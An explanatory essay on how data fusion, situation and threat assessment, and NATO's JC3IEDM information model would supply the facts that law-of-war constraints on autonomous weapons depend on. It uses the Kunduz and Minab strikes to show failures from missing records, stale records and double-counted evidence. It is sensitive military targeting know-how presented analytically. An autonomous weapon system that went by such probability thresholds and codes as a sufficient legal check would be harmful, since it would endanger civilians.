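# Automated situation assessment and military ontologies as a basis for ethical limits on autonomous weapons

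## Why would an ethical rule for weapons depend on data fusion?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares this definition with eleven other official ones. Some researchers want to keep such weapons within the law of war by writing parts of that law as formal rules, which software would check before each attack. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is one such proposal. A rule of this kind is a weapon constraint, which forbids, permits or requires an attack when stated facts hold. The checking software needs another system to supply those facts in machine-readable form. Armed forces have systems for this, but built them mainly for other jobs, such as following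 aircraft or passing reports between headquarters.

A machine can apply the rule "do not attack near a hospital" only if some system has recorded that a building is a hospital, where it is, and how far the target is from it. More careful wording would not remove the need for those records.

### From a sensor to a refusal

Suppose an armed drone has a truck in view, and the rule's limit is 500 metres. The drone's sensors, such as a camera, a radar and a radio receiver, turn physical signals into data. This data consists of pixels and echoes that have not yet been identified as a truck. Software has to pick out a patch of pixels that moves together and infer that patches in successive frames come from the same object. It can then open a track, a running record of the object's estimated position, movement and identity, though the object's existence is also an estimate.

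A radar may measure the truck's distance well and its shape badly, and a camera the reverse, so it pays to combine them. This is data fusion. Alan Steinberg, in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* (2006), defines it as estimating or predicting the state of some aspect of the world on the basis of multiple data. (The field's standard scheme, the JDL model, sorts this work into levels, from raw signals up to predicted effects.)

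A drone usually gets a hospital's location from a database rather than from its own camera. A camera can show a large building with a courtyard, but whether it is a hospital depends on what people do inside. Unless there is a red cross on the roof, the staff have to send their coordinates to a headquarters, where a clerk types them into a database. For the drone to use that entry, the two computers need a common format, which an information model provides. An information model is an agreed structure of entities, attributes and codes that lets command systems exchange data, so that "facility, type hospital, at this position" means the same in both systems.

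An ontology goes further than a list of codes because it is a formal vocabulary of classes, relations and axioms from which software can draw inferences. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a 1977 treaty that lawyers call Additional Protocol I, counts blood transfusion centres and medical depots as "medical units" along with hospitals (Article 8(e)). If the system has only a list of codes, a rule about hospitals does not cover a building coded as a blood bank. An ontology can include the axiom that hospitals and blood banks are both medical units. A rule about medical units then covers blood banks even if its author never thought of them, as long as whoever wrote the axiom did.

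The next step is to find the relation between the truck and the hospital, which here is a distance. Neither record contains it, but software can calculate it from the two positions. Distance is one of the easiest relations to determine. Steinberg lists others that matter for understanding a situation, including organisational roles, ownership, legal conventions, and what people believe or fear. Most of these, Steinberg notes, cannot be observed directly, so a system has to infer them from the properties and behaviour of the related things.

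Now the constraint has something to work on:

> Forbid an attack on *t* if there is a *b* such that hospital(*b*) and distance(*t*, *b*) < 500 m.

If the calculated distance is 520 metres, the check passes and the drone may fire. But both positions are estimates. If the error in the distance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 metres, there is about a one in four chance that the truck is actually inside the limit. To reduce that chance to one in a hundred, a designer has to make the software refuse to fire at any calculated distance under about 570 metres. So even this simple constraint requires a decision about how much doubt to accept, and a fusion system whose error estimates are sound.

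A missing record is worse than an imprecise one. If no database entry describes the building as a hospital, no *b* meets the rule's condition, so the software permits the attack even though every component has worked as its designer intended.

### Two strikes on protected buildings

Two American strikes show where the targeting process can fail. People chose the targets in both, so neither shows how an autonomous weapon would behave, but a machine would have used the same records.

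On 3 October 2015 an AC-130U gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). US Central Command (CENTCOM) said the strike killed at least 30 people; MSF later put the number at 42. CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* confirms that MSF had given US officials the correct coordinates and that the military's "No Strike List" database had the hospital's correct location. The aircrew had no ready access to that database. The Intercept's *Pentagon Denies War Crimes Allegations in Kunduz Hospital Killings* (2016) reports General Joseph Votel's explanation that the aircraft had left more than an hour early and nobody had loaded the list.

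Afghan forces had passed on correct coordinates for a Taliban-held building, but when the crew entered them, the aircraft's system pointed to an open field. The crew then searched by eye for a building that matched a description given over the radio, according to the official report quoted by KPBS (2016). They settled on the hospital, about 400 metres from the intended building.

Whether a hospital rule would have stopped this attack depends on which position was checked. If the list had been on board and the limit was 300 metres, a check on the coordinates of the *intended* target would have permitted the attack, because that target was some 400 metres from the hospital. A check on the point where the guns were actually aiming would have blocked it.

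MSF staff began calling US officials at about 2:19 a.m., eleven minutes after the firing started. The gunship stopped at about 2:38. For those nineteen minutes, the information that the target was a hospital was inside the American system but had not reached the people who needed it. One of the remedies that CENTCOM (2016) announced was to pre-load the No Strike List, which already included the hospital, into aircraft systems so that crews could use it.

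In the second case the record itself was wrong. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The New York Times (2026), citing the preliminary findings of a military investigation, reported that officers had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence and that the school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. The full findings may alter this account. In October 2026 Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the Pentagon's report until after the midterm elections. A constraint against attacking schools that relied on the official target database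 would not have stopped the strike, because the database listed the site as a naval facility.

### Situation awareness and situation assessment

CENTCOM lists poor "situational awareness" among the human errors at Kunduz. The term is used in the study of pilots and other operators. The most influential account of it, published by Mica Endsley in 1995, divides situation awareness into three stages: perception (noticing what is present), comprehension (understanding what it means) and projection (anticipating what will happen next). The Kunduz crew perceived a building but wrongly comprehended it as a Taliban position, so anything they projected rested on that mistake.

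In a passage reproduced in Human Factors 101's *Situation awareness*, Endsley also distinguishes situation awareness, a state of knowledge, from situation assessment, the process by which a person reaches that state. Data fusion engineers use "situation assessment" more specifically, generally for a process carried out by a computer. Steinberg uses it to mean inferring relations among things, inferring the state of things from their relations, and recognising what sort of situation they form.

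NATO defines an autonomous system, in the wording that Taddeo and Blanchard give, as one that acts on acquired knowledge and "an evolving situational awareness". The phrase is harmless if it means a set of estimates that the system keeps up to date, but misleading if readers take it to include all three of Endsley's stages (perception, comprehension and projection). A system that records a place only as "building, 60 metres by 40" has reached perception but not yet comprehension.

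### Distinction and proportionality

"Do not attack near a hospital" is an engineer's rule, since Additional Protocol I sets no minimum distance from hospitals. Under Article 12(1), a medical unit may never be the object of attack, and the general rule on incidental harm covers harm to a hospital from a strike on something else. The treaty invites the warring parties to notify each other of where their fixed medical units are, but a party that has received no notice must still respect them (Article 12(3)). The formula above therefore permits an attack when a nearby hospital is missing from the database, although the missing entry gives no permission in law.

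Under Article 13, a civilian hospital can also lose its protection, but only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning has gone unheeded. The presence of armed sentries or wounded soldiers does not count as such an act. Even if a drone correctly detects rifles and uniforms there, those detections alone do not make the hospital a lawful target.

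Two general rules underlie these details. The first is distinction, which ethicists and engineers often call "discrimination". Parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives (Article 48). Civilians may not be the object of attack, except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities" (Article 51(2) and (3)). An object is a military objective only if its "nature, location, purpose or use" makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time (Article 52(2)).

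Distinction also includes rules for cases of doubt. If it is doubtful whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one (Article 50(1)). If it is doubtful whether a school, a house or a place of worship is being used for the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not (Article 52(3)). A programmer could write both rules as defaults. But the second covers only objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", so someone must first have recorded that the building is a school. Minab's entry still read "naval facility", so the default would not have applied.

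Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. An attack is unlawful if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage the attacker may expect would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated" (Article 51(5)(b)). Those who plan or decide on an attack must not launch it if it would fail this test (Article 57(2)(a)(iii)), and an attack already under way must stop if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive (Article 57(2)(b)). Assessing proportionality belongs to Endsley's third stage because it requires predicting both the harm and the military advantage, which even complete knowledge of where everyone is now would not provide.

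The ICRC's online casebook on the law of war summarizes the two rules similarly: attackers may directly target only combatants, fighters, civilians directly participating in hostilities and military objectives, and incidental harm to civilians may not be excessive. Protocol I had 175 ratifications as of June 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed, but distinction and proportionality also bind those states as customary law.

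### Accuracy and richness

Taddeo and Blanchard observe that distinction is a problem for autonomous weapons because present systems cannot analyse their context precisely enough to identify legitimate targets. This could mean two different things, and the difference matters.

It could mean that the systems make too many mistakes, such as mistaking a bus for a troop carrier or placing a building 100 metres from where it stands. This is a question of accuracy, which covers how often the entries in the machine's picture are true and how close its measurements are to the real values. Better sensors, fresher data and better software all help, and a link between the analyst's tool and the target database would too.

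A system's picture of a situation can be accurate and still leave out the facts that the rules depend on. A system might correctly locate every object and classify each as a person, vehicle, or building. It still could not apply the rule that a civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, because its vocabulary is not rich enough to express "civilian" or "direct part".

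Steinberg gives a small example of the same gap. Knowing that someone is healthy, wealthy and wise doesn't let anyone infer that this person is married to a particular other person. Measuring health and wealth more exactly wouldn't help, because marriage is a relation between two people and needs different evidence. Many of the facts that the two rules depend on also seem to be relations. Whether a farmer with a rifle belongs to an armed group depends on the farmer's relation to an organisation, and a building's use depends on its relation to the people in it.

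A programmer can add a field called "taking a direct part in hostilities" in an afternoon, but the system then needs relevant evidence to fill it in and keep it current, since under the treaty the answer can change from one hour to the next. If the system fills the field by guesswork, its description of the situation is more detailed but inaccurate, and it is probably more dangerous than before, because the constraint now runs and returns an answer. If nobody adds the field, an ordinary performance test will not reveal the gap. Such a test compares the system's labels with the true ones, and a system that can choose only from "person", "vehicle" and "building" can get every label right.

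## What do situation assessment and threat assessment compute?

Situation assessment, level 2 of the JDL model, estimates relations, such as whether a farmer belongs to an armed group. Level 3, impact or threat assessment, predicts what the parties may do and what effects their actions would have. Both typically output a statement with a probability, such as "this radar and this launcher belong to the same missile battery, 0.69". A weapon constraint could use such a statement as one of its facts, so it matters how the probability is calculated.

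### The JDL model

The Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL) were a US government committee that oversaw defence research. In 1984, Franklin White and two other researchers brought one of its panels a plan for matching up intercepted radar signals. According to White's account in Perspectives on Information Fusion (2024), the panel replied that this was a small part of a much larger problem and told them to cover data from every kind of sensor and source. The new Data Fusion Subpanel chose to define common terms for a scattered field rather than build systems. Its members debated draft models from 1985 to 1987, agreed on one soon afterwards, and in 1991 published what is now called the original JDL model. White and four colleagues write in Perspectives on Information Fusion (2023) that they made the model up.

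Researchers have revised the JDL data fusion model several times. The original had levels 1 to 4 and used military terms. In the late 1990s Alan Steinberg, Christopher Bowman and White added level 0, for signals, and widened level 3 from threats to impacts of any kind. In 2004 *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, added advice on unreliable sources, conflicts between levels, and fusion spread across many computers.

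| Level | Usual name | What it estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signal assessment | Signals and features | These pulses come from one transmitter |
| 1 | Object assessment | One object's type, identity, position and movement | The transmitter is a fire-control radar on the north ridge |
| 2 | Situation assessment | Relations among objects, and the situation they form | The radar and a launcher belong to one battery |
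| 3 | Impact or threat assessment | Courses of action and their effects | The battery will probably fire if an aircraft comes within 20 km |
| 4 | Process refinement, or system assessment | The fusion system's own performance and needs | The radar's position is too uncertain, so a drone should look again |
| 5 (proposed) | User refinement | How people understand and steer the process | The operator trusts an identification too much |

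Level 5 is the least settled. According to Passmore, in *Reclassifying Fusion*, Erik Blasch and Susan Plano proposed it in 2002 because earlier versions left the human operator out of the model. Llinas and colleagues declined to adopt it because it was not yet in common use. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality*, a 2025 survey, describes the JDL model as the de facto standard and treats level 5 as an ordinary part of it. In the 2023 article, White and colleagues regard level 5, and much of level 4, as controlling the system rather than estimating the world.

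The levels classify tasks and do not describe an algorithm or fix an order of work. Llinas and colleagues point out that software can run level 3 directly on the results of level 1, and that one thing can be the subject of several levels at once. An infantry brigade, for example, is an individual with a position and a heading at level 1, and a structure of units with roles at level 2. *Knowledge Processing Middleware* (2005), which describes a system built for an unmanned aircraft, reports that the layers interacted too much to be sensibly specified and implemented separately. This complicates any plan to certify the object tracker first and the situation software later.

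The term "level 2" does not always mean situation assessment. Passmore catalogued 1,647 fusion methods and found the term used for situation assessment, merging image features and merging decisions. A product sold as "level 2 fusion" may therefore not estimate any relations.

### From objects to relations

Steinberg set out five patterns of inference for levels 2 and 3 in slides for a talk, dated November 2005 and published in 2006. A surface-to-air missile battery, which needs launchers to fire its missiles and a radar to guide them, can illustrate all five.

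1. *From states to relations.* One object is a radar that guides a certain missile, the other is a launcher for that missile, and they stand 600 metres apart. They probably belong together. In symbols, R₁(x), R₂(y) → R₃(x, y).
2. *From relations to states.* A fire-control radar is of little use alone, so its presence suggests launchers that no sensor has seen. It can also turn "truck, probably" into "launcher, probably".
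3. *From relations to other relations.* Steinberg's example is Communicating(x, y) → Cooperating(x, y).
4. *Recognising a situation.* A radar, three launchers and a command vehicle, suitably arranged and in radio contact, make up a battery ready to fire.
5. *Predicting a situation.* If the crews are folding their antennas now, the field will probably be empty in an hour.

The arrows stand for uncertain inferences, and some are much weaker than others. Two people talking by radio may be cooperating, or they may be negotiating a surrender. For the fourth pattern, Steinberg's chapter in a handbook on data fusion covers link analysis (following chains of contacts), graph matching (comparing the observed network with a stored one) and templates (checking off a list of expected features). For all three, someone must decide beforehand what kind of structure to look for.

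The distance in the hospital rule can be calculated from the objects' positions, but Steinberg warns that a system generally cannot derive relations from what it knows about each object. For example, two identical radars could stand at opposite corners of a square, with two identical launchers at the other corners. Each radar guides one launcher, so there are two possible pairings. Every object has the same type, position and speed under both, so the system cannot use those properties to tell which pairing is correct. It needs other evidence, such as a cable between a radar and a launcher, or a launcher that turns whenever one particular radar turns.

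The number of possibilities also grows fast with the number of objects. Ten objects make 45 pairs, and if each pair either cooperates or doesn't, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns of cooperation. Passmore gives this growth as one reason relational fusion needs different methods from tracking.

Steinberg sorts relations into five kinds, all of which can hold between a radar and a launcher. The relation may be logical (both are, by definition, air-defence equipment), physical (they are 600 metres apart), functional (the radar guides the launcher's missiles), conventional (the same army owns both) or cognitive (the launcher's crew believes what the radar's crew reports).

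### Writing a relation down

For all of these statements Steinberg uses one format, the infon. The term comes from Keith Devlin's situation theory, on which the Situation Theory Ontology also draws. An infon is a unit of information of the form

> η = (r, x₁, …, xₙ, h, k, p)

where r is a relation, x₁ to xₙ are the participants, h is a place, k a time and p a probability. The battery example becomes (same-battery, radar 7, launcher 3, north ridge, 14:00, 0.69). Devlin's own version ends in a 1 or a 0, for true or false. Steinberg replaced that with a probability so that software could reason with doubtful information.

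Infons can record beliefs because one infon can contain another. "With probability 0.8, the battery commander believes that the approaching aircraft is a bomber" is an infon whose relation is *believes* and whose second participant is a whole situation. Further nesting can record what the pilot believes the commander believes. A format that stores only objects and their properties cannot represent these nested beliefs.

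A situation is a set of infons, often a fuzzy set, in which an infon can be a member to a degree. Steinberg (2016), in *Situations and Contexts*, defines a situation more simply as a set of relationships. He calls it a context when it creates expectations about the things in it or is relevant to the problem being solved. For example, an announced air-defence exercise is a context for a radar that has just switched on, whose signal would mean something else on the first night of a war.

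The infon has a slot for the time, so a program can let old statements expire, but it has no slot for the source. This omission becomes important once reports start to circulate. Steinberg's notation for a complete hypothesis partly makes up for it, because it refers to each object by the set of measurements from which the software inferred it.

### Where the 0.69 comes from

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software has to judge whether radar 7 and launcher 3 belong to one battery. Before any specific evidence, its designers assign this a prior probability of 0.2. An antenna then picks up a radio exchange between the two. This happens 45% of the time when a radar and a launcher share a battery and 5% of the time when they don't, so the likelihood ratio is 45/5, or 9.

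The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives 2.25, and converting back gives 2.25 / 3.25, which is about 0.69.

A real picture has hundreds of statements that bear on one another, and Steinberg proposes belief propagation for combining them. Each unknown becomes a node in a graph, and a line joins two nodes when the state of one affects the likely state of the other. The belief that a node is in state x is

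> b(x) = k · φ(x) · m₁(x) · m₂(x) · … · mₙ(x)

Here φ(x) is the node's local evidence, each m is a "message" from a neighbouring node, and k is a constant that makes the beliefs add up to 1. A message is a list of numbers, one for each state of the receiving node, and a higher number means a better fit with the evidence on the neighbour's side. In the example, the prior can serve as the local term, 0.2 for "same battery" and 0.8 for "different", and the message from the radio exchange is 0.45 and 0.05. The products are 0.09 and 0.04, so the belief in "same battery" is 0.09 / 0.13, or 0.69 as before.

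To compute a message, the software goes through the neighbour's possible states. It weights each state by the neighbour's local evidence, by the state's compatibility with x, and by the messages the neighbour has received from all its other neighbours. It leaves out the receiving node's message so that the node's own belief doesn't come straight back to it as if it were new evidence.

The result depends heavily on the prior of 0.2. With a prior of 0.05, the same radio exchange gives a probability of 0.32, and with a prior of 0.5 it gives 0.90. An army may have decent figures on how a regular opponent arranges its batteries, but for a militia that captured two launchers last month, it probably has only someone's opinion to rely on. Steinberg lists how to get predictable performance "without high-confidence prior models" as an open question.

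The likelihood ratio of 9 is no more reliable than the prior of 0.2 if the source may be deceptive. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the enemy is staging radio traffic, and that staged traffic turns up 45% of the time whether or not the two units share a battery. The chance of hearing an exchange between unrelated units then rises from 5% to 13%, the likelihood ratio drops to about 3.5, and the probability that the two share a battery falls from 0.69 to 0.46. The sources Steinberg considers range from fully controlled sensors, through employees and partners, to news websites and enemy decoys, and he advises that a fusion system has to estimate the trustworthiness of each one from everything else it receives. Llinas and colleagues observe that most common fusion methods assume all sources are equally reliable.

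### Counting one report twice

A headquarters then sends a second report that radar 7 and launcher 3 have been in radio contact. If a different antenna heard a separate exchange, and the two observations are independent apart from their common cause, the software should multiply the odds by 9 again, which raises them to 20.25 and the probability to 0.95.

But the headquarters may only have reworded the first antenna's report and passed it on. That adds no new evidence, so the probability should stay at 0.69. Software that multiplies anyway, as it would for real confirmation, gets 0.95. The repeated report would then wrongly satisfy a weapon constraint that requires a probability of at least 0.9.

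Engineers call this "data incest" or "rumour propagation". In an example from *State Estimation* (2026), two agents pass a single estimate back and forth, and each merges the other's copy with its own as though it were new information. Both agents' stated error shrinks towards zero, although they still have only the original measurement.

Counting the same estimate twice can also undermine the hospital rule. When the distance error had a standard deviation of 30 metres, the drone had to hold its fire if the estimated distance was below about 570 metres. Merging two copies of an estimate as if they were independent halves its variance, so two rounds of copying and merging cut the stated deviation to 15 metres. The software would then fire at an estimated 535 metres and report a one in a hundred chance that the truck is inside the limit, when the actual chance is about one in eight.

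Copying between headquarters is the most obvious way to count evidence twice, but not the only one. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) compares this double counting to a known weakness of belief propagation, which counts local messages more than once on a graph with loops and gives only approximate answers. Belief propagation bars a node from sending a belief straight back to the node it came from, but the belief can still return through a loop. Military units form many loops. For example, a radar is related to a launcher, the launcher to a command vehicle, and the command vehicle to the radar.

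Two of Steinberg's patterns can form a loop. Software may decide that a blurred truck is a launcher because a radar is nearby (pattern 2), then conclude that a battery is present because a launcher is near the radar (pattern 1). Each step looks reasonable, but the software has counted the radar as evidence twice.

An exact remedy is to multiply the two parties' odds and divide by the odds they already share. Suppose two headquarters each hold odds of 2.25. If both relied on the same report, the shared odds are also 2.25, and the combined odds are 2.25 × 2.25 / 2.25 = 2.25, so the probability stays at 0.69. If they had separate reports, they share only the prior odds of 0.25, and the same formula gives odds of 20.25, or a probability of 0.95. It is hard to know which case applies. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) explains that the exact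 method has to track the pedigree of every piece of information sent or received in all earlier exchanges.

When engineers don't know how much information two estimates share, they can use covariance intersection, which Chee-Yee Chong, Felix Govaers and Wolfgang Koch describe in another article in the 2023 issue of Perspectives on Information Fusion. Ordinary fusion adds the precisions of the two estimates, whereas covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them, so combining two identical copies yields a result no more precise than either one. However, combining two equally precise measurements doesn't improve precision even when they are independent. The method also needs numerical error estimates, which sentences in intelligence summaries don't have.

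### What tracking has and situation assessment lacks

Steinberg explains that tracking, at level 1, is easier than levels 2 and 3 because physics limits both what the object can do and which data could matter. An aircraft that was at a known point four seconds ago, flying at 250 metres per second, is now within about a kilometre of that point, so a tracker can ignore every radar echo outside that region. Engineers call the region a validation gate. When the question is who belongs to which battery, relevant evidence "can come from 'anywhere'", including a fuel receipt or a family connection, and the software needs some theory of the situation before it can identify what is relevant.

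Levels 2 and 3 also use weaker causal models than Level 1. Level 1 relies on models of motion and of how a target looks to a sensor. Levels 2 and 3 rely mostly on models of human and group behaviour, such as how people coordinate, what they notice and what they value. These models are weaker because physics limits an aircraft's motion more strictly than orders limit what its crew does.

White and colleagues argue in a 2023 article that this distinction does not require two separate kinds of mathematics. Numerical methods can also be applied to relations and symbolic methods to target types, and recognising a situation is much like recognising an object. They add that machine learning may infer situations directly from measurements, without first listing objects. This seems right about the methods, but it does not provide better evidence of what a crew intends, and a learned model still needs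 correctly labelled examples of situations.

Llinas and colleagues describe a three-step process for developing and applying behaviour models, using a terrorist cell as their example. First, an analyst uses data mining to find a suspicious pattern of contacts, payments and simultaneous activities. The analyst then generalises the pattern into a model and tests it on further data. Finally, fusion software searches live data for other groups that match the model. Llinas and colleagues consider this process necessary because irregular opponents are too unpredictable for the templates that armies built from captured equipment and long study of regular forces.

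The template's weak point is that it generalises from a few known cases. Even a good template can mislead when what it describes is rare. If 10 of 10,000 groups of people are terrorist cells, a template that matches 90% of the cells and 1% of the innocent groups will flag 9 cells and about 100 innocent groups. A flagged group then has roughly an 8% chance of being a cell. Reporting "matches the terrorist-cell template" as though it meant "is a terrorist cell" ignores the prior probability that a group is a cell, which is 0.1% in this example.

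### Threat as capability, opportunity and intent

Level 3 assesses what may happen. For deliberate attacks, Steinberg adopts a definition by Eric Little and Galina Rogova, who treat a threat as the product of capability, opportunity and intent, so there is no threat if any of the three is absent. Capability covers weapons, materials, skills and the means of delivery. Opportunity covers access to a target and the target's weaknesses. Intent ranges from an agent's broad aims, such as security or revenge, through its choice of means, to the particular targets and effects it wants. An allied battery within range of an aircraft is not a threat under this definition, because its crew has the capability and opportunity to shoot the aircraft down but not the intent.

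As a rough illustration, threat can be treated as the product of the probabilities of capability, opportunity and intent. If capability is 0.9 and opportunity is 0.8, raising intent from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the threat from about 0.07 to 0.36. Sensors can help a fair amount in estimating capability and opportunity, but the threat in this example still changes fivefold with intent. The factors also depend on one another, because people acquire weapons for a purpose and act on the opportunities they *believe* they have. This is one reason Steinberg wants a notation that can represent beliefs.

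His version of level 3 includes the effects of one's own plans on the other side. In his air-strike example, the attackers prepare, launch, approach, release their weapons and assess the damage, while the defenders get successive chances to detect, track and engage them. The predictions are conditional, such as that the battery will probably see the aircraft at a certain point if it takes a certain route. Llinas and colleagues give a narrower example of level 3, the consequences of enemy activity for "one's own assets and goals". That assessment includes the family living next to the battery only if someone has made the family's safety one of the goals.

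Most published methods for threat assessment have the more modest aim of telling a commander which approaching objects to worry about. They commonly infer intent from speed, heading, altitude and whether a fire-control radar has switched on. *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment* is fairly close to Steinberg's scheme. It represents a threat as a network of entities and relations, and estimates it from evidence of intent and capability. It uses belief functions, which allow some belief to remain uncommitted. For example, evidence might support "hostile" to degree 0.5 and "not hostile" to degree 0.2, leaving 0.3 for "could be either".

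*A method of Risk Analysis and threat management using analytic hierarchy process* (2026) ranks aircraft by range, speed, altitude, lethality, intent and angle of attack. A decision maker sets the weights of these six criteria by comparing them in pairs, which takes 15 comparisons. Because intent is an input, a person or program must judge it before the ranking can be computed. The ranking also always puts some aircraft first, even when none is dangerous. This does no harm when an officer uses the ranking to decide where to look first, but a constraint that permitted attacks on "the highest-ranked threat" would permit an attack even when no aircraft was dangerous.

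*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) describes a system in which one component computes threat level from aircraft type alone. The paper sorts aircraft types into low, medium and high threat groups, and the component adds up its belief in the types in each group. If it assigns a belief of 0.6 to "fighter" and fighters are in the high group, the aircraft scores at least 0.6 for high threat. The paper's rationale is that a fighter is generally more likely to be hostile than an airliner, which is a sensible starting assumption. But the score doesn't depend on what the aircraft is doing, so a fighter on a bombing run gets the same score as one whose pilot is defecting.

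## What can military information models say about people and places?

NATO members agreed on the Joint Consultation, Command and Control Information Exchange Data Model (JC3IEDM), an information model for exchanging records such as a hospital's type and position, and standardised it as STANAG 5525 (a STANAG is a NATO standardisation agreement). Much of the model's data dictionary is public, so anyone can look up which facts a weapon constraint could use.

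*An Object-Oriented XML Schema for the MIP Joint Command, Control, and Consultation* (Gerz, Loaiza and Chaum, 2006) explains why armies want a shared model. If each army designs its own, software has to translate between the models, and the translation is usually incomplete and ambiguous. For example, one army may use "medical post" for a field hospital with surgeons, while another uses it for a tent with a stretcher.

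### The main entities of JC3IEDM

Agreement took a long time. NATO's Military Committee stated the need in 1976, according to the Object Management Group's *Shared Operational Picture Exchange Services (SOPES) Information Exchange Data Model (IEDM)* (2009), an industry standard that incorporates JC3IEDM. An army programme began work around 1980. In 1998, project managers from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States founded the Multilateral Interoperability Programme (MIP), which later merged with the army programme and extended its land-warfare model to sea, air and joint operations. Gerz (2010), in *The Future of the JC3IEDM*, counts 149 entities (kinds of record, much like tables in a database) in an early version and 273 in version 3.0.2.

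| Entity | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object item | One particular person, organisation, facility, feature or piece of equipment | The clinic on Mill Road |
| Object type | A class of things | Clinic |
| Location | A point, line, area or volume | The clinic's coordinates |
| Action | A planned task or an event | A strike planned for 06:00 |
| Capability | What an object or type can do | A launcher's ability to fire a certain missile |
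| Affiliation | A country, or an ethnic, religious or functional group | A relief organisation's religion |
| Reporting data | The source, quality and timing of other data | A patrol reported this at 14:00 |
| Candidate target list | Proposed targets and their approvals | Three bridges, two of them approved |
| Rule of engagement | Mandatory guidance for an activity | A written order on when to fire |

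JC3IEDM distinguishes particular things from classes of things. For example, the clinic on Mill Road is an object item, "clinic" is an object type, and a separate record links the two. The Object Management Group defines that link as a "perceived classification" and also uses "perceived" to define an object's condition and hostility. So each record is a report of what some organisation believes. If a patrol mistakes a truck for a launcher, the database will link the truck to the type "launcher" until someone corrects the record.

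### A sample record

The record below uses fields from the published lists to describe an invented clinic. The values are made up and written in words, where a real system would often use a code of up to six characters.

| Field | Value | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Mill Road clinic | Free text |
| Object type | Medical facility | Link to a type record |
| Position | Latitude and longitude | Numbers |
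| Horizontal accuracy | 35 m | Number |
| Hostility status | Neutral | Code, optional |
| Operational status | Operating | Code |
| Occupied beds | 36 | Number |
| Surgery backlog | 9 hours | Duration |
| Source reliability | B | Code |
| Reported at | 3 May, 14:00 | Date and time |
| Effective until | (blank) | Date and time |

The 500-metre hospital rule needs only the type and the position. The accuracy figure is a "probable circular error", the radius of a circle that has a 50% chance of containing the true position. If the errors are normally distributed, 35 metres means a standard deviation of about 30 metres in each direction. A programmer must make that conversion before using the figure to calculate the distance within which the drone must hold its fire.

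The name is free text, so a clerk could type "Mill Road clinic (now barracks?)", but a rule that tests only the codes would give the same answer as before.

In Gerz's diagram of the model, an object can have any number of hostility records, including none. Hostility is also optional in a NATO intelligence system's status report on ground-support equipment for ballistic missiles, according to the NCI Agency's *INTEL-FS Spiral 2* (2023). The report must identify the equipment, but its country, evaluation and description are optional too, and the description is plain text.

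A blank field can block or permit an attack, depending on how the rule is worded. A rule that forbids attacks on objects coded "neutral" allows an attack on an object with no code, while a rule that permits attacks only on objects coded "hostile" blocks it. The second wording is safer when data is missing, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever assigns the code "hostile".

### What the hostility codes mean

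JC3IEDM's hostility codes build on a set of standard identities that NATO forces use for tracks and map symbols.

| Identity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | Nobody has yet tried to identify the object |
| Unknown | Someone has evaluated the object but could not identify it |
| Assumed friend | Its characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest that it is friendly or neutral |
| Friend | It belongs to a friendly country or group |
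| Neutral | It appears neither to support nor to oppose friendly forces |
| Suspect | It may be hostile, judging by its characteristics, behaviour, origin or nationality |
| Hostile | It belongs to an opposing side and contributes to the threat to friendly forces |

There are also codes for training. A "faker", for instance, is a friendly aircraft playing the enemy in an exercise.

These definitions cover which side an object is on and how dangerous it is to friendly forces, not whether the law allows an attack on it. They can also be met with weak evidence. For example, an operator may label an aircraft "suspect" because of where it took off, even if it has done nothing threatening.

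The hostility record stores a code, such as "suspect", "hostile" or "unknown", but has no field for a probability. If fusion software estimates a 0.69 chance that a vehicle is hostile, someone has to choose which code to store. Two armies with different thresholds can store different codes for the same evidence, and a third army that receives the codes cannot recover the 0.69. A weapon constraint that requires a probability of at least 0.9 therefore could not be checked using these records.

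### People, patients and places of worship

The Object Management Group defines a person as a human being "to whom military or civilian significance is attached". The person record has fields for date of birth, blood type, gender and whether the person professes a religion. A separate status record covers availability for duty, physical condition, a further qualifier for health, radiation dose and whether the person is in reserve. A soldier's wounds fit under physical condition. Capture has no field, so it would probably go under availability for duty. Most of these fields help a personnel officer work out how many people can report for duty.

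The model can represent civilians. A person type has a category, a subcategory and a rank, which can be a civil grade. Gerz's attribute list also includes civilian posts, a code that separates military from civilian aircraft types, and private-sector organisations, which the Object Management Group defines broadly enough to include relief charities. A database can therefore record that a farmer is a civilian. Whoever fills in the category makes that classification, and the model does not prescribe what evidence they need.

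JC3IEDM can also be used to record how many people are at an object without naming them. Each group account gives the number of people of one type, and can divide them by age group, gender, language or medical priority. A headquarters could use one to record 40 children sheltering in a warehouse, but someone would have to count the children first and count again when some of them leave.

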